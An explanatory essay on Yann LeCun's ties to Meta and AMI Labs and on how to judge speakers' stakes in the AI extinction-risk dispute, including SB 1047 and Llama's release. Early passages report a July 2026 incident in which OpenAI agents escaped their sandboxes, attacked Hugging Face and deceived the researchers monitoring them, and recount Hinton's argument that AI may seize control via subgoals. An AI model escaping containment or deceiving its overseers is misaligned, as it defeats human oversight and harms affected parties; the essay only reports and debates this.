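# Yann LeCun's corporate ties and the question of who is independent in the AI risk dispute

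## The three prizewinners, their dispute and what counts as a stake

Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are computer scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's nearest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, for their work on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI. Journalists often call them the "godfathers" of the field. They now disagree about existential risk, the possibility that AI ends humanity or permanently ruins its future. Hinton and Bengio take it seriously and want governments to act, while LeCun dismisses it. Much of the dispute has shifted from the danger itself to the motives of the people describing it.

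A *warner*, for short, is someone who says AI could cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. A *sceptic* is someone who rejects that danger or calls it remote. (A sceptic in this sense may think AI enormously useful.)

Deep learning means training a network of many simple units arranged in layers. The computer measures the error in the network's guess, then adjusts the strength of every connection to bring the next guess closer. Hinton, with David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams, popularized the standard method for calculating these adjustments in 1986. LeCun built networks for images in the late 1980s and trained them to read handwritten digits. Around 2000, Bengio and his colleagues trained a network to predict the next word of a text. Developers still train large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, in much the same way, but on a vastly larger scale.

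So all three know how these systems learn about as well as anyone alive, and the prize is no reason to believe one of them over the others. Inventing a technology also doesn't make someone good at forecasting its effects on civilisation.

Their jobs differ more than their credentials. LeCun worked for Meta from 2013 to 2025 and then co-founded AMI Labs, a Paris company. According to *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026), it builds world models for industry. These are AI systems that learn to predict how a situation will change and how actions will affect it. Hinton sold his company to Google and left Google ten years later, in 2023, so that he could speak freely, according to *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame* (Rogelberg, 2026). He is now an emeritus professor at Toronto. Bengio is a professor in Montreal and the founder of LawZero,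 a nonprofit that researches safer AI.

### What each man says now

The headline of Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, merges two answers LeCun gave Fortune for the article, published on 1 October 2026. In the text, "zero concerns" refers to a recent run of incidents in which AI agents had escaped their developers' control. On extinction, LeCun said he was not worried "at all". The best known of the incidents was an attack in July 2026 by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun blamed the sandboxes, the sealed-off computing environments that should have held the agents, calling them "leaky and horribly designed", and said the incidents were "totally preventable".

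He gave more of his reasoning in Seoul on 12 October, where he called an AI takeover science fiction and opposed calls to slow development, according to the Korean reporter 박 (2026) in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He said present systems mostly replay knowledge that people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software. He argued that progress comes gradually and in many fields at once, so no superhuman AI will suddenly appear and seize control. He also said that, with suitable safety standards, developing AI is safer than building a jet aircraft. In saying so, he concedes that standards are needed. His exception for mathematics and software is also wide, because building AI consists largely of both.

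Hinton usually puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10% to 20%. Reports differ on the period this covers. Rogelberg applies it to the time after superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) arrives, while Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, applies it to the coming decades. According to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), a Chinese account of an interview he gave the BBC in September, Hinton said that 10% seemed a not unreasonable figure, that it would be silly to say 1%, and that nobody really knows how to make a proper estimate. He added that he once expected the danger in 30 to 50 years and now thinks it may be 10 years away or less.

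Six weeks later, the El País headline for Alpañés (2026), *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI*, had him saying 1% after all, which is hard to reconcile with his other statements. In November he again said "a significant chance" when Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, asked whether AI might exterminate mankind. The safest reading is that he thinks the risk is far too large to ignore but doesn't hold any precise number very firmly.

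Hinton argues that the danger comes from subgoals, the intermediate aims that a system works out for itself on the way to the goal its users set. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) gives his example of an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide. A moderately intelligent AI might conclude that the best way is to get rid of people, while a really smart one would see that the people giving the order wanted a better world to live in. But even a benevolent system much cleverer than its users might often take control away from them simply because that gets the job done. Hinton wants governments to have independent evaluators test AI models, and he compares regulation to a car's steering wheel rather than its brakes.

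Bengio sounds both more hopeful and more alarmed. Goldman's *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix* (2026) reports that in January 2026 he said his optimism had risen "by a big margin". The reason was his research at LawZero on what he calls Scientist AI, a system that would make honest predictions about the world and have no goals of its own. By September he was telling the news agency AFP that humanity is "losing control" of the technology and needs guardrails like those on nuclear arms (RTL Today, *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP*, 2026). He sounded no calmer in November, in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. He can be both hopeful and alarmed because he believes that people can build safe AI but that the leading companies are not building it.

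LeCun and Hinton agree that the agents in the Hugging Face attack were pursuing the goal they had been given. LeCun says they were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", and Hinton says that the main concern of such systems "is to achieve whatever goal you give them". LeCun finds this reassuring because he thinks a better sandbox would have solved the problem. Hinton sees the pursuit of the goal as the problem, because the agents also worked out how to cooperate and how to deceive the researchers watching them, and a cleverer system would be harder to contain. They also disagree about how fast AI will progress. Kennedy reports that Hinton thinks AI is close to improving itself without human help. That would undercut LeCun's picture of gradual progress.

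No experiment available today settles either point, so readers without technical training have to rely on someone else's judgement. They can reasonably ask what that person stands to gain.

### The two charges

Some critics charge that the people warning about AI gain from alarm. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, puts the chance of an AI doomsday at 0% and says the AI leaders who talk about it "must be doing it for ulterior reasons" (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). France's finance minister, Roland Lescure, argues that America's AI giants ask for regulation because it would slow everyone behind them and keep them in first place, as the Norwegian site Digi.no reports in *Professor med KI-advarsel*. LeCun told Forlini that many people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push".

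Most of this criticism is aimed at companies, and neither Hinton nor Bengio runs one that sells AI. A charge of self-interest against them would have to be that they gain attention, research money or the laws they want. Huang has criticized Hinton by name, but for inaccuracy rather than self-interest. He said that all of Hinton's predictions have been wrong and that the extinction figure is "not grounded on science". Whether Huang is right doesn't depend on whether Hinton has anything to gain.

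The countercharge is that LeCun benefits when people worry less about AI risk. For twelve years he was paid by a company that was building AI and had reason to dislike restrictions on it. He now chairs AMI Labs, whose prospects improve if investors decide that LLMs are a dead end and if governments leave developers alone. If it is fair to ask how Bengio's nonprofit benefits from fear of AI, the same kind of question applies to AMI Labs, which stands to gain from public confidence.

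### Five kinds of stake

A *stake* is anything a speaker stands to gain or lose if people believe a claim. The word covers more than money, and five kinds matter here.

Pay is the most obvious stake. Hinton was a vice president at Google until 2023, and telling newspapers that AI might kill everyone would have put his salary at risk. This gave him a financial reason to stay quiet until he left.

People who leave an AI company can keep a financial stake in it. In September 2026 a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, with a public warning about extinction. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning and a sceptic, was unimpressed by such resignations. He told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that the young people who resign claim to be giving up money but already have their stock options, the right to buy shares in the company.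 If he is right, resigning cost them less than it seemed to. But that doesn't mean they profited from raising the alarm, since the shares would presumably fall if the public believed the warning and governments halted development.

A research programme is a stake for anyone who needs funders to share their view of what matters. LawZero has received CAN$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). Its case for support is strongest if AI is dangerous and a technical remedy is within reach, and Bengio says both are true. LeCun is in a similar position because his company is developing a new approach to AI. In an April lecture, he said that LLMs are not the future and that AI needs a new approach, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to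 AI* (2026).

Another kind of stake is a policy outcome, meaning a law or rule that the speaker wants or wants to avoid. Lescure's accusation is an example. He fears *regulatory capture*, in which an industry or some of its firms shape rules to serve themselves. A policy stake need not involve profit. Hinton briefed American senators in September and told reporters afterwards that Congress may have only a year left to impose safety measures. He wants those measures whether or not they earn him anything, and a person who wants a law has a reason to describe the danger vividly.

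Reputation is the hardest kind of stake to measure. Jordan says that researchers who resign know they will attract attention and come to look very important. Established scientists worry instead about having been wrong in public. LeCun has called an AI takeover science fiction, and Hinton has told television viewers that it might come within ten years, so changing position would embarrass either of them. Since everyone with a public opinion has this stake, it does little to distinguish one speaker from another.

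### Stake, bias and error

People arguing about motives often confuse having a stake with being biased by it, or being biased with being wrong. LeCun has an interest in AMI Labs, but that does not show that the interest has biased his judgement. Even if it has, he could still be right about whether AI will wipe out humanity.

A stake can plausibly bias someone without making them dishonest. Talking to Goldman about the leading AI labs, Bengio described what psychologists call motivated cognition, in which people do not "allow certain thoughts to arise" when those thoughts threaten their picture of themselves. He said he had experienced his own AI research that way until he began thinking about whether his children would have a future. This is one man's recollection and proves nothing about LeCun, but it shows how a sincere person can be biased, so vouching for a speaker's honesty doesn't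 answer the charge of bias.

But a stake can also result from an opinion. LeCun may say that LLMs are a dead end because he sells an alternative, or he may have started selling it because he already believed that. Bengio may have founded LawZero because he was frightened. An outsider who sees only a person's views and ties at one moment can't tell which came first.

The step from bias to error is weaker still, because a biased person can be right. LeCun's complaint that many AI labs don't understand cybersecurity suits him, since he competes with them. But Forlini notes that an OpenAI safety researcher made the same complaint that week and gave it as a main reason why AI may do great harm. LeCun, a sceptic, draws the opposite conclusion, so the complaint can't be dismissed by pointing to either one's motives.

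### Five steps for judging a speaker

A reader can put any speaker in this dispute through the same procedure.

1. List the stakes. Go through pay, shares, research programme, policy outcome and reputation, past as well as present, with dates and amounts where they are public.

2. Ask which claims each stake favours. It will seldom favour everything the person says. An interest in world models favours the claim that LLMs are limited. It has much less to do with whether some later and cleverer kind of AI would be safe. Look also for a *statement against interest*, a claim that would cost the speaker something if people believed it. Huang has said that AI labs which lack control should not ship, Constantin reports. Nvidia sells chips to AI labs, so that remark deserves more weight than his 0%.

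3. Compare the dates of jobs and opinions. If the opinion came first, the job cannot have produced it, though it may have hardened it. If the opinion arrived with the job, suspicion is reasonable, but it isn't proof.

4. Set a *discount*, the amount by which to lower the weight of someone's word because of a stake. The discount applies to the word alone. An argument or a piece of evidence that others can check keeps its full force whoever presents it. Nor does discounting turn testimony upside down: a reader who ignores LeCun's reassurance completely has lost a reason for calm and has not gained a reason for fear.

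5. Apply the same steps to everyone, including the people who make the accusations. Huang's company profits when AI grows quickly. Lescure speaks for a country whose own AI firms are trying to catch up with the American ones. Even Jordan, who sells no AI, holds a research chair in Paris devoted to AI as an economic phenomenon, and such work looks more urgent if superintelligence is a fantasy.

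## What LeCun held at Meta and which of his claims served the company

LeCun joined Facebook, now Meta, in December 2013 as the founding director of FAIR, its AI research laboratory. In 2018 he gave up running FAIR and became the company's chief AI scientist, a post he kept until he left in 2025. *Yann LeCun's Home Page* listed his rank as vice president.

LeCun was also a professor at New York University (NYU) throughout his time at Meta. He has taught there since 2003, according to *The rise of Yann LeCun* (Smith, 2025), and *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) lists him as holding a chair there after he left Meta. The chair gave him some protection, because if Meta had dismissed him over something he said in public, he would have lost an income but not his profession. It didn't make him a disinterested academic, though, since he also worked for a company with an interest in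 AI policy. Anyone who introduced him in those years simply as an NYU professor left that out.

Outsiders don't know how large LeCun's financial stake in Meta was. US law requires listed companies to disclose the pay of their chief executive, finance chief and three other best-paid executive officers. Meta did not list LeCun among them, so those filings give no salary or shareholding for him. Large technology companies usually pay senior staff partly in shares, so he probably received some in his twelve years there. How many he received, and whether he still has them, is private. In 2025 Meta offered some researchers at rival companies as much as $100 million, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, but recruitment offers are a poor guide to what it paid LeCun.

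The missing figure probably matters less than it seems. Meta earns most of its revenue from advertising, so a law on advanced AI models would have been a small influence on its share price. If LeCun had contradicted the company on policy, he would mainly have risked his post, his laboratory's budget and his influence over what Meta did.

### How freely he could speak

For most of his time at Meta, LeCun seems to have had about as much freedom as a company scientist can get. FAIR published its research, and he argued on social media with whoever challenged him. He also publicly criticized LLMs while Meta was building them.

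In June 2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its 28-year-old chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new division for advanced AI. LeCun, who had reported to Chris Cox, the chief product officer, now reported to Wang. In an interview with the Financial Times as he was leaving, LeCun made light of the change, saying "You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do." Ngo (2026) notes in *AI godfather Yann LeCun calls Meta billionaire AI chief Alexandr Wang ‘inexperienced’* that, by LeCun's account, Wang never actively directed his work.

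The change to FAIR seems to have mattered more to LeCun than the change of boss. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* summarizes his 2026 account at VivaTech, a Paris technology fair. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had created a new laboratory to connect FAIR with the teams building Llama, the company's family of LLMs, which drew FAIR into those teams' short-term goals. There was also talk of restricting what researchers could publish. Smith reports that former employees had already told Fortune that FAIR was "dying a slow death". In October Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division, and in November LeCun's plan to leave became public.

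LeCun left when his freedom shrank, despite whatever Meta was paying him, and that counts in his favour. But his leaving is evidence only about his freedom to do research and to criticize LLMs. He and Meta wanted much the same thing on AI risk and regulation, so nobody there had a reason to silence him on those subjects.

### His part in the Llama 2 decision

LeCun depended on Meta, but he also helped decide what it did. He said at VivaTech that Meta's leaders had debated every week whether to release Llama 2, with him and Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, arguing vehemently that they should. Finally Zuckerberg said: "Yeah, we're going to open source Llama 2. Tell me how." (Meta and LeCun say "open source". Strictly, Meta released open weights, the trained parameters, under a licence with some restrictions, and kept the training data to itself.)

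LeCun himself is the source of this story, and it reflects well on him. It is also hard to square with his testimony to the US Senate. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023. On 19 September, in *Testimony of Yann LeCun*, LeCun (2023) told the Select Committee on Intelligence that his work at Meta "does not involve developing products or policies". He added that he advised the company on AI strategy, so he did not hide that he had a say. But a senator would probably not have guessed that he had spent weeks pressing Meta's leaders to release its main AI model.

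LeCun mentioned his NYU chair, but he testified as "Chief AI Scientist, Meta" and often spoke for the company, using phrases such as "At Meta, we believe" and "We joined these commitments". He also listed the five principles behind Meta's responsible-AI work. The testimony is best read as Meta's position, presented by its most distinguished scientist. Part of his value to the company was that, as a Turing Award winner, he could argue for open weights with more authority than a lobbyist.

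LeCun won the argument over Llama 2 but lost several others at Meta. He tried for years to interest its leaders in a scheme for countries to train one model jointly while each kept its own data at home. He also raised the idea at the UN Security Council. In an interview quoted in Belshaw's *On the importance of Open Source AI*, he says it "didn't quite fly" at Meta. He told the Financial Times that FAIR had plenty of new ideas, but that the product teams stuck to what was safe and proven. He also could not stop Meta from staking its future on LLMs.

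### How giving models away paid Meta

OpenAI sells access to its models, so if it published the weights of its best one, customers could run the model without paying OpenAI. Meta had few such sales to lose. It needed LLMs for its own apps anyway, and giving the weights away cost it little once it had paid for the training.

A good free model also makes it harder for other companies to charge much for a similar one. In early 2024 the journalist Perrigo, who had just interviewed LeCun, wrote that Meta's strategy put "unwelcome pressure" on its rivals' AI businesses. Some people thought this pressure was Meta's whole aim. According to The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI’s ‘open source’ evangelist* (2024), doubters argued that Meta had come late to AI and was giving away a powerful model to open up the field to competition.

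Next, outside developers start to build on the free model. LeCun told the senators that an open model could become an industry standard, much like the internet of 1992. A company that owns the standard gains a lot, because outsiders find the model's faults and write tools for it, and new engineers already know how to use it. By August 2024 people had downloaded Llama more than 300 million times, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, concludes that Llama gave the company influence over the whole field even though Meta's rivals made more revenue from their models.

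Perrigo also credits the strategy with attracting talented researchers and helping Meta's shares reach record highs. The point about talent is easy to believe, but the share price is harder to attribute to the strategy because it depends so much on Meta's advertising business.

Openness was also useful in politics. LeCun told the Senate that sharing models would help the United States improve them faster than its adversaries could. Zuckerberg made a similar case in August 2026, when he urged Washington to remove obstacles for American open models competing with Chinese ones.

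Meta's commitment to open models lasted only as long as it suited the business. In the year before that appeal, the company had mixed open releases with closed ones. It returned to openness with a family of small models called Muse Glimmer and a promise to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market. Nolan suggests that Meta was trying to regain momentum after falling behind OpenAI and Anthropic. LeCun was still campaigning for open models at VivaTech, when Meta had largely stopped releasing its own and no longer employed him. That is decent evidence that he believes what he says about openness, though his belief was still useful to Meta while he worked there.

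### What SB 1047 threatened to cost

The clearest test of Meta's interest is a California bill, SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. The state senate passed it 32 to 1 in May. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained the June version in detail in *SB 1047* (2024).

The bill applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, at a cost of over $100 million. That was roughly ten times the computing power used to train any model at the time, so the bill would not have covered the Llama models already in use. Before training a covered model, a developer had to write a safety plan and build in a way to shut the model down. Before releasing it, the developer had to assess whether it could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure.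 If the risk was unreasonable, the developer could not release the model.

Any company training so large a model would have had these duties, but they were heavier for one that published its weights. If someone had downloaded a covered model from Meta and trained it further to help with weapons, the bill would still have treated the result as a derivative of Meta's model, unless the extra training took more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Before training the original, Meta would have needed a written plan that gave "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risks from such derivatives. OpenAI could monitor how customers used its models and cut them off, but Meta could not recall weights that thousands of people had already copied.

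The committee supported the bill but doubted that a developer could meet this duty, writing, "It is not clear that this is possible". According to OpenAI, a model's behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 new examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens, or fragments of words. Leaked figures suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many. Someone else could therefore alter a model at trivial expense, far below the point at which responsibility would pass to them.

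Meta's complaint about the bill thus had a real basis, whatever the company stood to gain by making it. But if nobody can vouch for a powerful model once its weights are public, a legislator might decide either to spare the developer from liability or that the developer shouldn't publish the weights. The better choice depends on how dangerous the model is, which is what LeCun and the warners disagree about.

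The fines would not have hurt Meta much. In the June version, a developer could be fined up to 10% of what it had spent on the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. For a $100 million model, the limits would be $10 million and $30 million. Meta spent hundreds of times as much on Scale AI a year later. The law firm Pillsbury gives the same percentages for the bill as passed, based on the cost of computing power. The larger threats were a ban on releasing a particular model and, if a model caused harm or was about to, a lawsuit by the state's attorney general for damages or deletion of the weights.

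### What Meta and LeCun said about the bill

In June 2024 Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president, sent Wiener a letter, which the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quotes. Sherman said that Meta shared the goal of developing the most capable models safely, but he objected that the bill required safety tests for which no benchmarks existed and placed "unrealistic obligations on open source providers". The Markup reports that he also thought the bill would discourage releases like Llama.

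Meta kept to this line. In August its state policy manager, Kevin McKinley, said the company agreed with Wiener's goals but was worried about the bill's effect on innovation, "particularly on open source innovation", according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI, also objected to the burdens on open-source development. Transformer's *Wiener* notes that Meta and IBM back the group.

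LeCun was blunter, writing on X on 12 July that the "ignominious" bill "would essentially kill open source AI" and significantly slow or stop innovation (Fortune, 2024). This greatly overstated the bill's reach. It set no rules for models that cost less than $100 million to train, and it required developers to build in a shutdown only for copies they controlled. A more defensible claim is that the bill might have discouraged Meta from publishing its largest future models. That would also have mattered to the many startups that can't afford to train their own, as Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* explains.

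In August Wiener softened the bill by dropping the planned regulatory agency and the perjury penalty and changing the legal standard developers had to meet. Anthropic, which had asked for changes, then said that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. In September more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in support of the bill, and Hinton endorsed it. LeCun, who still opposed the bill, replied that many of its supporters had a "distorted view" of what AI would soon be able to do, VentureBeat reported. He attributed this to inexperience, naivety about how hard the next steps would be, and "wild overestimates of their employer's lead".

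Meta and LeCun therefore opposed the bill for different reasons. Meta objected that the bill relied on tests that didn't exist and imposed duties that were impossible to meet, which could be true even if advanced AI were dangerous. LeCun also argued that the dangerous systems were not coming soon. If he was right, the bill's details hardly mattered, because it would have regulated something that didn't exist. This argument was broader than Meta's, and Meta's policy staff did not have to make it themselves.

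Many people who didn't work for Meta also opposed the bill. *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) names the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li among the critics, and eight Californian members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom asking for a veto. So a person could reach LeCun's position without having his job. Some opponents feared that the bill would concentrate AI in a few rich companies, but Meta and Google, two of the richest, both opposed it.

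Newsom vetoed SB 1047 at the end of September 2024.

### Sorting the claims

Many of LeCun's statements at Meta had nothing to do with legislation. In early 2024, he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*) that intelligent beings can understand the physical world, remember, reason and plan, and that LLMs can do none of these, or only in a very primitive way. Around the same time, he told Perrigo that the idea of AI as an existential risk was "preposterous". In the interview he gave on leaving Meta, he admitted that the published test results for Llama 4, the LLM Meta released in April 2025, had been "fudged a little bit" because the team had used different versions of the model for different tests.

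The table sorts LeCun's main claims by their effect on Meta at the time he made them. "Served" means only that Meta was better off if people believed the claim. It leaves open whether the claim was true and whether he would have made it anyway.

| Claim | Source | Effect on Meta | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing AI models openly makes AI safer and gives more people access | LeCun, Senate, 2023 | Served | Meta was giving models away while its main rivals sold access |
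| The White House's voluntary commitments strike a reasonable balance | LeCun, Senate, 2023 | Served | Meta had already signed them, and he said it had been doing such things for years |
| Existential risk from AI is "preposterous" | Perrigo, 2024 | Served | It weakens the case for restricting powerful models |
| SB 1047 would kill open-source AI | Fortune, July 2024 | Served | Meta was lobbying against the bill |
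| Supporters of SB 1047 overrate what AI will soon do | VentureBeat, September 2024 | Served | It makes the bill look unnecessary |
| Not every model can or should be open | LeCun, Senate, 2023 | Neutral | It left Meta and its rivals equally free to choose |
| Human-level AI needs memory, planning and a grasp of the physical world | Lex Fridman Podcast, 2024 | Neutral | Meta was paying for research on this as well as for LLMs |
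| LLMs are a dead end on the way to superintelligence | The Decoder, on his departure | Against | Meta had just spent billions on an LLM-based plan |
| The Llama 4 results were "fudged a little bit" | The Decoder, on his departure | Against | It damaged trust in Meta's models |
| Alexandr Wang has no experience of research | The Decoder, on his departure | Against | Wang was running Meta's most important AI project |

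Some of these classifications are debatable. A chief scientist who plays down what AI can do might hurt a company that wants investors to be excited about its AI. But the claims still divide clearly by subject. The ones that hurt Meta are about its research strategy, test results and management. The ones about danger and regulation all helped Meta, except for a mild remark that some models should stay closed.

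LeCun made the three damaging remarks in an interview about his departure, when Meta could no longer do much to him and he was starting his own company. He had been making the remark about LLMs for much longer, which makes it the best evidence of his independence.

### Whether his dissent on LLMs extends to risk

LeCun's defenders can make a good case from that history that he was not a mere mouthpiece for Meta. He doubted in public that LLMs would lead to human-level intelligence while his employer was spending heavily on them. This became awkward after the 2025 reorganisation, when Meta was recruiting people who were, in LeCun's phrase, "completely LLM-pilled", and its own chief scientist was telling them they had picked the wrong technology. He told the Financial Times he was sure that many people at Meta, "including perhaps Alex", would have liked him to stop calling LLMs a dead end,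 but that his integrity as a scientist would not allow it.

His words are slightly weaker evidence than they first appear. LeCun was describing what he believed his colleagues wanted, and he did not say that anyone had ordered him to stop. He also limited his criticism. In a talk he gave while still at Meta, he called LLMs useful and said they were a dead end only as a route to superintelligence, according to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*. Meta could tolerate that for a long time because it was funding both LLMs and world models. LeCun said at VivaTech that Zuckerberg and Bosworth backed FAIR's work on world models. While they did, his criticism of LLMs was also an argument for his own laboratory's budget. It came into sharp conflict with Meta's strategy only in 2025, and by November he was leaving the company.

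A bigger problem with using his dissent as proof that he is independent about risk is that calling LLMs a dead end also makes AI look safe for now. The leading systems are LLMs, so if LLMs can't become superintelligent, nobody is close to building a superintelligence, and laws to control one can wait. People who worked on Meta's lobbying had reason to like that conclusion, even though his claim about LLMs was one that people who worked on its models had reason to dislike.

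Meta evidently saw no harm in the premise in 2023. LeCun told the Senate that LLMs had limited abilities to reason, and that even the most powerful AI systems were "quite far from approximating human intelligence". He said that a child can quickly learn to clear the table and fill the dishwasher, but that no robot could. This might have sounded to a job candidate like a warning about Meta's plans, but it was reassuring to a senator wondering whether to regulate the company. A year later he used the same doubts about AI's progress to argue against SB 1047.

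A claim about risk that went against Meta's interests would be better evidence of LeCun's independence. He could, for example, have said that a future Llama model would be too dangerous to release, or called for binding limits that Meta opposed. His Senate testimony made no such claim. He told the senators that bad actors would misuse AI, as they had misused earlier technologies for phishing and misinformation, and he welcomed work with regulators on transparency and testing. But he proposed no limit on what a company could train or publish.

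Even so, LeCun kept arguing that LLMs are limited when it displeased Meta, which makes it more likely that he sincerely believes it. That belief is a large part of why he isn't worried about the near future. His persistence also counts against the suspicion that he plays down AI's abilities to please the company.

But sincerity doesn't make him a reliable forecaster. LeCun admitted to the Senate that the success of LLMs had surprised people in the field, "including me". In 2024 he told Fridman that LLMs "can't really reason" and "certainly can't plan". By 2026 he was calling them superhuman at some coding, and the exception he made in Seoul was for mathematics and software, which both involve a great deal of reasoning.

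Other parts of his case do not concern LLMs, so his dissent does not support them. He told Perrigo that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. People want power because they evolved as social animals with hierarchies, he said, whereas orangutans live alone and have no such drive. He argued that AI would have only the goals people gave it, and that if someone built a malicious AI, "smarter, good AIs" would defeat it, much as police and armies deal with criminals. Perrigo objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which they would not have in a world of open models. LeCun answered that Americans can buy guns anywhere, and that he considered guns a much bigger danger to them than AI.

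These arguments closely fitted Meta's interests. The last one even implies that the spread of powerful models is a form of protection, provided that the defenders' models stay ahead. The argument about orangutans also doesn't address Hinton's point about subgoals, which doesn't require an AI to want power for its own sake.

This matters more if LeCun is right about LLMs. Smith reports that LeCun has said world models may take about a decade to mature. If they then succeed where LLMs failed, he will no longer be able to cite the limits of LLMs as a reason for calm. He will have to rely on his arguments about domination and good AI, which never required him to disagree with Meta.

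## What LeCun stands to gain from AMI Labs

LeCun is now trying to make world models succeed through his own company. By December 2025, a month after his plan to leave Meta became public, the company existed in Paris as PengyouCo, with €10,000 of share capital, according to The French Tech Journal, which tracks its filings. In January 2026 it became Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, or AMI Labs.

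LeCun is the executive chairman of AMI Labs, so he works for the company as well as chairing its board. He provides its scientific programme and most of its fame. The chief executive is Alexandre LeBrun, a French entrepreneur who sold an earlier start-up to Meta in 2015 and later founded Nabla, a health-technology firm.

He also kept his chair at New York University, and the two jobs overlap. In October 2026 he and four co-authors published a paper, all listing AMI as their affiliation. The lead author is a doctoral student whom LeCun advises at the university and who has been an intern at AMI since May.

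### What the company is building

On its website, AMI Labs promises systems that understand the real world, have persistent memory, can reason and plan, and "are controllable and safe". Built In's *Yann LeCun Thinks We’re Building AI All Wrong* describes the company's goal as AI that reasons and plans with human-level intelligence.

The technical idea is LeCun's joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Some video systems learn by predicting the next frame, much as an LLM predicts the next word. But much of what a camera records is unpredictable, such as the exact movement of leaves in the wind, and a system that tries to predict all of it wastes most of its resources. A JEPA first compresses each scene into an abstract summary that leaves out such details, then predicts the next summary. If it also takes a robot's possible actions as input, it can plan by predicting where each sequence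 of actions would lead and picking the one whose result is closest to the goal.

So far this has produced research but no product. The October paper stacked several JEPAs, with the upper levels predicting further ahead. With three levels, success in a simulated maze rose from 18% to 73%, according to The French Tech Journal's *The AMI Labs Observatory*. The same week, another project scaled the approach up to 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and trained it for several kinds of robot. These results are respectable but still far from factory use.

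LeBrun has said that AMI needs at least 12 months of fundamental research before any real-world application. AMI will then try industrial process control, factory automation, wearable devices and healthcare, according to IO+, a Dutch technology site. LeCun hopes to have applications for aircraft engines, cars and robots in three to five years, Global Finance reports. In October 2026 AMI signed memoranda of understanding, which usually don't commit anyone to buy anything, with G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, and one of G42's portfolio companies (TradeArabia, *G42 and Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs sign MoUs*, 2026).

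For some years, AMI's value will depend on investors' expectations and hardly at all on sales, so its chairman's public opinions about the future of AI are commercially important.

### The money and the people behind it

Fortune (2025) reported that LeCun was in talks in December 2025 to raise money for his new company at a valuation of about $3.5 billion, less than a month after he announced his departure from Meta. Bloomberg Law's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reports that AMI announced on 10 March 2026 that it had raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion "not including dollars raised". This is a *pre-money valuation*, the agreed value of a company before the new investment is added, and Gide, a law firm that advised several of the investors, uses the same term. Fortune (2026) ranks the round second among start-ups' first large fundraisings,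 behind the $2 billion that the American company Thinking Machines Lab raised in 2025.

Bezos Expeditions, which invests Jeff Bezos's money, co-led the round with the venture capital firms Cathay Innovation, Greycroft, Hiro Capital and HV Capital. The French Tech Journal's *AMI Labs*, a directory of the company's backers and staff, also lists Nvidia, Samsung, Toyota's venture arm, Singapore's state investor Temasek and the French public investment bank Bpifrance. Individual investors include former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, French telecoms billionaire Xavier Niel and Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web. Dana Settle, a partner at Greycroft, sits on the board.

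Investors in AMI's $1.03 billion round didn't have to share LeCun's conviction that LLMs are a dead end, although The Next Web (2026) wrote that they had put their money behind it. Headline, one of the venture firms, also owns part of Mistral, a French company that builds LLMs. One of the individual backers has invested in Anthropic. Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone. People who own some of each can make money whichever technology wins. And an investor who thought AMI had a one-in-twenty chance of being worth $100 billion could rationally pay this price while believing that it would probably fail. The round is evidence that rich and well-informed people think LeCun might be right about world models, but it is weak evidence about LLMs and no evidence about extinction.

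Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, shares LeCun's scepticism about AI risk, now owns part of LeCun's company. Both men held their views before the investment, so it can't explain why they agree, but it is relevant to anyone counting independent sceptics.

### What is left of the tie to Meta

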